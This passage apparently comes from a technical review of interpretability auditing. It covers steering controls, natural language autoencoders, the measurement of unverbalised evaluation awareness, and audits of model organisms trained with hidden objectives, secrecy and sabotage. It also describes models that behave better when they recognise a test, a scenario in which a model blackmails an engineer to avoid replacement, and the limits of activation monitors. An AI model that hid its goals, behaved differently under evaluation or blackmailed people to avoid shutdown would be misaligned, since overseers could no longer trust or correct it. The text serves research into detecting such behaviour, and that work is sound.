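Almost any large edit changes what a model writes, so the auditor has to show that the particular direction matters. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a well-controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its reasoning with a paragraph that starts with "Wait" or something similar. Vitenko took NLA descriptions of activations at paragraph breaks and rewrote the last part of each to predict either a doubt or an ordinary next step. The NLA's reconstructor turned each rewrite into a direction, which Vitenko added at that one break with $\alpha = 0.25$. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with a doubt:

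| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random direction of equal length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

This model's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any direction chosen in advance. A random edit changes the activation as much as the real edit does but contains almost none of the intended concept. The random edit had little effect here, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the results. The opposite edit is a stricter control because it comes from the same procedure as the real edit and differs only in meaning.

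Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. An auditor who tried only one high strength might have concluded that every direction represented doubt. Anthropic steered SAE features at settings from −20 to 20 and found that the model's capabilities degraded significantly outside −5 to 5.

A fluency check can set the upper limit. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) allowed only edits that kept at least 99% of the model's score on ordinary text. The score is $1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so a loss of 3 could rise to at most 3.04.

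The auditor should also test the edit on unrelated prompts, where the feature should make no difference, and on harder versions of the original task. Vitenko took the edits towards continuing from 35 places in one solution, averaged them, and added the resulting direction at paragraph breaks throughout new solutions, with $\alpha = 1$. On 997 easy maths questions, this shortened the output by 42.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. None of three random directions shortened the output. But on competition problems, the same edit lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

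### Why either result can mislead

An intervention can show that a direction affects behaviour even if the auditor has mislabelled the direction. Suppose $b$ and $r$ are perpendicular directions, where $b$ represents a model's belief that it is being tested and $r$ represents its readiness to mention such suspicions. An auditor who finds $v = 0.8\,b + 0.6\,r$ might label it "evaluation awareness". Subtracting 5 units of $v$ lowers the belief by 4 and the readiness by 3. If the model then stops mentioning tests, either change could be the cause.

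A commenter raised this problem in an online discussion Hua started about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Steering had made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Opus 4.5 may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or steering may have removed the remarks without removing the suspicion.

In Vitenko's results, the direction built from edited descriptions and another built from average activations each removed about 90% of the doubting paragraphs, but the first shortened the model's reasoning by 55% and the second by 27%. Both could reasonably be named "doubt", but that name would hide the large difference in their effects.

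A failed intervention is also weak evidence against a feature's description, because a direction that detects a concept well may have little effect on behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold compared ways of building a feature for a known concept, using 15 tasks and ten models. Directions based on average activations were best at detection. Directions based on gradients, which measure how a small change in the activation would affect the answer, changed behaviour about twice as much when added to the same activations. SAE features had the weakest effect on behaviour, so steering with one can do very little even if its description is accurate.

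The edit may also come too late or in the wrong place, because later tokens may already have copied the information through attention. Removing it from one token leaves those copies intact. How the auditor combines edits can matter too. Vitenko's edit towards doubt worked at single paragraph breaks, but a fixed direction built from such edits did not add doubts over whole solutions.

### Edits outside the model's normal range

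With $\alpha = 1$, adding a vector at right angles to an activation and of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. The model may never generate a similar activation on its own, and its later layers may produce nonsense in response. The auditor then can't tell whether steering failed because the feature had the wrong name or because the edit damaged the activation.

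To repair such damage, Luo and colleagues use their Generative Latent Prior (GLP), the diffusion model trained to restore noisy activations. They mix the edited activation half and half with random noise, then have GLP remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides the unnatural details and GLP replaces them with typical ones, while a strong edit towards a concept tends to survive.

The test used 500 randomly chosen SAE directions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model judged how well each output matched the feature's description and how fluent it was. With GLP, the outputs matched the descriptions better at the same level of fluency. For example, steering with a feature for scientific testing methods had made the model repeat a phrase about "the determination of the method". After GLP corrected the activations, the model wrote a sentence about following an official testing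 body. Some SAE features had therefore failed at steering because the edits produced unnatural activations, so their descriptions may still have been right.

GLP also improved the balance between effect and fluency for three personality traits in the instruction-tuned model. For the "evil" trait, text steered at strength 3 with GLP was as fluent as text steered at strength 2 without it, but it scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, and the examples were still hard to follow. In a separate test on sentiment, GLP helped most when the added vector was longer than the average activation.

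In an audit for a rare flaw, the correction might erase the auditor's edit, because a denoiser pulls activations towards common ones. In the earlier two-coordinate example, it nearly erased an unusual combination of values. The auditor should therefore measure the feature again after denoising, and denoise some unedited activations to see what the correction does by itself.

### Editing a description

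With an NLA, an auditor can specify an intervention in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the description $z$ of an activation, edit it to get $z'$, and pass both through the reconstructor $R$. They then steer with the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The researchers first tried this on the rhyme about a carrot. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the line ending in "grab it", the NLA's description of the next token, a line break, mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then added the resulting vector at the line break only. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

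The researchers estimated that the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An auditor who had tried only the replacement on Opus 4.6 might have wrongly rejected the description.

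Replacement may be less reliable because the reconstructor's errors are large compared with the effect of an edit. Denamganaï found that changing one token of a description rotated the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. Taking the difference between the original and edited reconstructions can cancel much of the error they share. However, a difference that small has to be scaled up about 18-fold to reach $\alpha = 0.5$, which also scales up any remaining error. Rewriting every mention of a rabbit presumably changes the reconstruction more than changing one token does.

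Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out another weakness of the rhyme test. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Their second test avoids this problem. The system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did.

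The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the bracket token that closes the reward function in the system prompt. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions, added the result at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Answers shifted from even to odd more than they did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't introduce the word "odd" or any particular number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer.

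The result is fragile, though, because whether Opus 4.6 answered with even or odd numbers depended on small details of the prompt and numerical details of how the model ran. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed the share of even answers, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The test also has a logical gap. The user had asked for an odd number, so any edit that made the model more obedient to the user would have had the same effect. A stricter test would start from a prompt that penalises even numbers and change "penalty" to "reward", so that a successful edit would make the model disobey.

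Šekrst and Geld, who criticised the reconstruction test, argue that interventions do test whether a description is true of the model's state. But these interventions don't show that the verbalizer's description was necessary. Vitenko acknowledges not having tried text written by hand. If an invented description of a rabbit poem, edited in the same way, gave the same vector, the rhyme test would show that the reconstructor can write "mouse" into the model, but it would be much weaker evidence that the verbalizer had read "rabbit" there.

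### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Counting how often models mention tests is an unreliable way to measure this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 did (45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5%), but it raised the subject unprompted less often (2.3%, compared with 11.0%).

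Asking the model afterwards also has problems, because the question prompts it to look for clues it may not have noticed while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested while it was responding. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and a grader checked each description for references to a test or benchmark. They counted the model as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

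They couldn't check the results against the model's actual belief, so they varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the readings changed accordingly.

The researchers compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real use, including some traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful. The NLA indicated awareness of being tested in 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. But 2 out of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the background rate, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%, so a rate just above 5% may be no higher than the background rate. Evaluations also look different from ordinary requests, and the NLA may have responded to an exam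 format even when the model did not think anyone was testing it.

The researchers built steering vectors from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't, and added them at every layer. A strength of $+0.1$ raised the model's measured awareness of being tested, and $-0.1$ lowered it, on all six evaluations they sampled. These included two exam benchmarks on which the model never mentioned a test. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, stronger negative steering steadily reduced both measured awareness and explicit mentions of being tested.

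The prompts stayed the same, so their wording alone can't explain these results. However, if the activations given to the NLA included the added vector, the NLA may simply have described it. Bazzani and Mossing showed that NLAs can do this by injecting vectors for 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B and testing whether their NLAs mentioned the concepts. Their standard NLA mentioned them more reliably at the injection layer, or six layers later, than at the layer it was trained on.

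Claude rewrote the user prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise and some rates were already low. The rewrites also removed exam formatting, which could explain some of the drop. The comparison between evaluations and deployment has the same weakness.

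The exception was the blackmail scenario, in which the model could threaten an engineer to avoid being replaced. This was the only evaluation where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the NLA detected less awareness than the model voiced. Sampling only some tokens explains part of the gap. If the relevant passage covers 50 tokens of a 4,000-token reply, 50 random samples have a 53% chance of missing it. But even tokens next to the passage gave descriptions that showed no awareness, so denser sampling might not have closed the gap.

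The percentages also depend on an arbitrary choice. If each description has a chance $p$ of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a transcript from $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is 10% for 10 tokens, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. A reading of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, or that it believes it is in a test in 20% of cases. If the number of tokens per transcript is the same, a higher $p$ still gives a higher reading, so the measure can be used to compare conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only for such comparisons.

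### Choosing manipulations that can disagree

The same approach works for other hidden states. Before running the tests, the auditor writes down how the reading should change under each of several manipulations, including some that should leave it unchanged. Results that match these predictions are most convincing when no single rival explanation predicts all of them. For evaluation awareness, exam formatting could explain the deployment and realism results but not the steering result. The auditor could test that explanation by comparing a casual message that announces a test with an exam question from a real student. The reading should be higher on the casual message if it tracks the model's belief that it is being tested, and higher on the exam question if it tracks format.

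The auditor also needs to vary the wording of each manipulation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) built evaluation-awareness directions from 36 combinations of wording, using the same tasks throughout. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, changing only the wording of the deployment prompt moved the correlation between measured awareness and model size from $-0.82$ to $+0.94$. A steering result from a single pair of prompts might therefore reflect the prompts' phrasing.

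Behaviour that depends on the belief can provide another check. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made it act as though it were deployed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used similar models and removed every detected mention of evaluation from the models' reasoning. The models still used type hints more often in evaluations, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another, so an auditor who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly thought the awareness was gone.

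Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that labels its own state. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to avoid discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. When the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1% on the same questions, so the symbol doesn't depend on exam format alone. The label is still imperfect because it tracks signs of a test question much better than suspicion about a user's motives.

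The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The best versions of each method had median AUROCs of only 0.66 for linear probes, 0.63 for activation oracles and 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words. They didn't test an NLA. Steering with the most effective direction could raise the symbol's rate on one set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, or lower it to 0.2%. That direction had a median AUROC of 0.49 when used as a detector at the same point, just before the model began its reasoning, which is no better than guessing.

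## Audits of models with a known hidden flaw

An auditor has to work out what is wrong with an unfamiliar model. Researchers test this skill by giving people or AI agents a model with a planted flaw and scoring their final reports. Several of these tests use the model trained to do what reward models rate highly.

### Human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, as a developer would. The fourth, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts and read the replies. About 450 of the 4.5 million sequences in the sample of pretraining text came from the synthetic documents on reward-model biases.

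To win, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself. The correct explanation was that it was exploiting biases it believed reward models had. The team also had to identify more than 90% of those biases. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about them:

| Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
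|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data, SAEs (one researcher) | An SAE feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then the same kind of feature | 11 | 31 |
| Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prompting, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| Prompts and replies only | Not discovered | 14 or more | 70 or more |

All three teams with training data won by finding the synthetic documents. They could then easily list the biases by searching the data or asking the model. The outside team found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified their cause. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each behaviour into the model separately.

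These times are weak evidence that SAEs help, because the teams differed in size and background. Marks and colleagues had also planned only one team with SAEs, but split it in two after one member found the documents within 90 minutes.

That researcher had examined the SAE features active on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors," and went through almost 200 before reaching one for reward-model bias. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. One of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The search used a small embedding model and no information from the organism, so the SAE may have succeeded only because the sentence and the documents were both about the behaviour of AI models.

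SAEs had a clearer advantage when the text wasn't about AI. One of the organism's habits is to add atomic numbers to its answers. When it did this in a reply about wedding rings, a feature for reward-model bias ranked 18th out of a million. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of a bias like this one. Across 100 ordinary queries, the same feature was active on 96% of the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Only 83 features were active there more than 90% of the time, so an auditor could have read them all. However, the researchers thought of looking there only after seeing the feature, and they had trained this SAE on text that included the synthetic documents.

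The team without SAEs relied on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. One prompt began the reply with a private note about what the model should not mention. The model then mentioned RLHF or reward models in 11% of continuations and described particular biases in 16%, even though its secrecy training had included attacks of this kind. The team also gave the model text that wasn't formatted as a conversation, and 57 of 500 completions revealed key information about the biases. Adding random noise to the activations revealed such information less than 1% of the time.

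The outside team could therefore, in principle, have won by prompting alone. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it had too many possible explanations to work through.

### Automated auditors

People can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know its hidden flaw. In 2025, Anthropic built an AI agent that could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers could run the agent many times from the same starting point and measure how much each tool improved its chances of finding the flaw.

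The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search mattered most for winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may not apply to other models.

Repeated runs help less in a real audit than in a test with a known flaw, because nobody can check the reports against the right answer. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, ten independent runs have about a 75% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

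Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with a target model to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to review many transcripts.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind test that included two benign models and three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither benign one. This was easier than a test of models that conceal their aims, because the sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing.

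### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in May 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. The auditor could talk to the organism, and in some runs it could also use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA at the same layer and only on generic text. Each run ended when the auditor submitted a report giving the root cause and the related behaviours it had found.

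Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using the root-cause standard described earlier. The researchers had extended the grading rule from 2025, which they thought gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rule until the grader agreed with them, and then kept the rule fixed for all runs. The change seems reasonable, but it helps tools that read activations, and the researchers were testing their own method.

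The benefit of an NLA depended on which training data the agent could search. The success rates in the first row come from Anthropic's announcement:

| Training data available | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | Success rose | No reliable gain |

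The 12–15% isn't comparable to the 2025 agent's 13%, because the auditor model and its software were different and the earlier agent's success depended on access to training data. The more important comparison is with agents that had no NLA, which almost never won without training data, even with other interpretability tools. Agents with an NLA did better but still failed in about six out of seven runs.

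In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA over the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but, as described earlier, none for the general concept. The NLA's success rate may also have depended on when its training stopped. Mentions of reward-model terms generally increased during training but spiked about halfway through, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

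Surprisingly, agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. Both groups had access to the synthetic documents, which were in the pretraining text. But the agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so when they had data from those stages, they mostly searched there. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. An NLA was close to a distraction in that setting, because one good search query was enough.

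NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. To see a bias, an agent has to send a prompt that triggers it, and the bias is then visible in the response without an NLA, as when a recipe includes chocolate. An NLA describes only the activations the agent gives it, so it probably can't reveal much about habits that the conversation doesn't trigger. The NLA instead helped by connecting a habit the agent had already seen to the general idea of reward-model bias.

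### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single model with a planted flaw can't show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning or KTO, a method that learns from examples of good and bad replies.

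An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. It could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. This rule is more generous than the one for the reward-model organism.

The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every reply. Behaviours that depended on context were much harder to find because the agent often never saw them.

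The best tools raised the success rate above 50% and needed no access to activations. They had another model write many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them, and gave the agent all the results. In one version, the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, and in the other it continued text that wasn't formatted as a conversation.

One model gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When it wrote the user's messages, some introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent could then compare the model's replies to those messages with its replies to others. This probably worked because the model had learned to imitate such users from the same conversations from which it learned the behaviour.

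Activation oracles were the best of the tools that read or changed the model's internals. On models trained with documents and ordinary secrecy fine-tuning, they beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. When the hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, the success rate was 88% with an oracle and 0% without one. On other behaviours, the oracles' answers were sometimes too general or too noisy to help. Steering vectors came next, with gains on six behaviours.

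SAEs helped less overall, but they also exposed the model's opposition to regulation. The SAE tool listed the features most active on 50 generic prompts, which for this model included AI governance and regulatory frameworks. The agent then questioned the model about regulation and confirmed that the model opposed it. Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs this way.

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an agent and checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed often did not make the agent more successful. Agents tended to use a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They followed false leads, especially from models steered towards honesty, which sometimes seemed misaligned when they weren't. They also saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

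This gap is a reason for caution about any tool that researchers have tested only in isolation, such as the reference atlas. It also means that the best prompting tools may get some of their advantage from delivering a large batch of results at once, which kept the agent from stopping after a few tries.

AuditBench came out two months before the NLA work and didn't include NLAs. The reward-model audit didn't include these prompting tools, so neither shows whether an NLA would still help an agent that already had the best prompting tools.

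### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these success rates depend on how researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from documents were substantially easier to audit than models that learned it from conversations. Before secrecy training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on 9%. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can evidently repeat them more easily.

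The reward-model organism was also trained on such descriptions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made it easier for the model to state its aim and may have made related SAE features easier to find. A flaw that develops naturally may never be stated explicitly in the training data. The NLA's 12–15% could therefore be too optimistic for a model that learned to please its reward model only by earning rewards.

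Planting a flaw can also make an audit unrealistically hard. The organism was trained to keep its aim secret, which might not be true of a model with a natural flaw. In AuditBench, models with KTO secrecy training were much harder to audit than those with ordinary fine-tuning. But the organism's secrecy training was short for technical reasons, and a more capable model might keep secrets better, so prefilling may not keep working.

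The best evidence on natural behaviour is less favourable to interpretability tools. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, no tool improved predictions about behaviour that nobody had planted, although the researchers had chosen each tool because it had helped in audits of fine-tuned models. The NLA helped explain Gemma's error with the misleading parameter names, but in other cases tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one, and these failures offset the successes.

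This result doesn't rule out a benefit in a real audit. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and a model's activations may represent an attempt to fool a grader more distinctly. Anyone able to run the model could also have settled each question by editing the prompt and sampling again, whereas auditors usually turn to internal evidence when no such check is available.

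Karvonen and colleagues also question how Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. For example, Anthropic might report that a model bypassed a permission and viewed doing so as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and a reading of its activations is weak evidence for that. Most case studies in the cards also lack a comparison with what a reader could infer from the transcript alone, so it is usually unclear how much the tool added. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

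### Use in practice

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The readings suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised the test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. At the time, NLAs were too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

By the end of the year, Anthropic had moved closer to routine use of these methods. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

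One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved outside planned tests, including by directing cyber exploits at real people and systems. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, which the transcript may not show.

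Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
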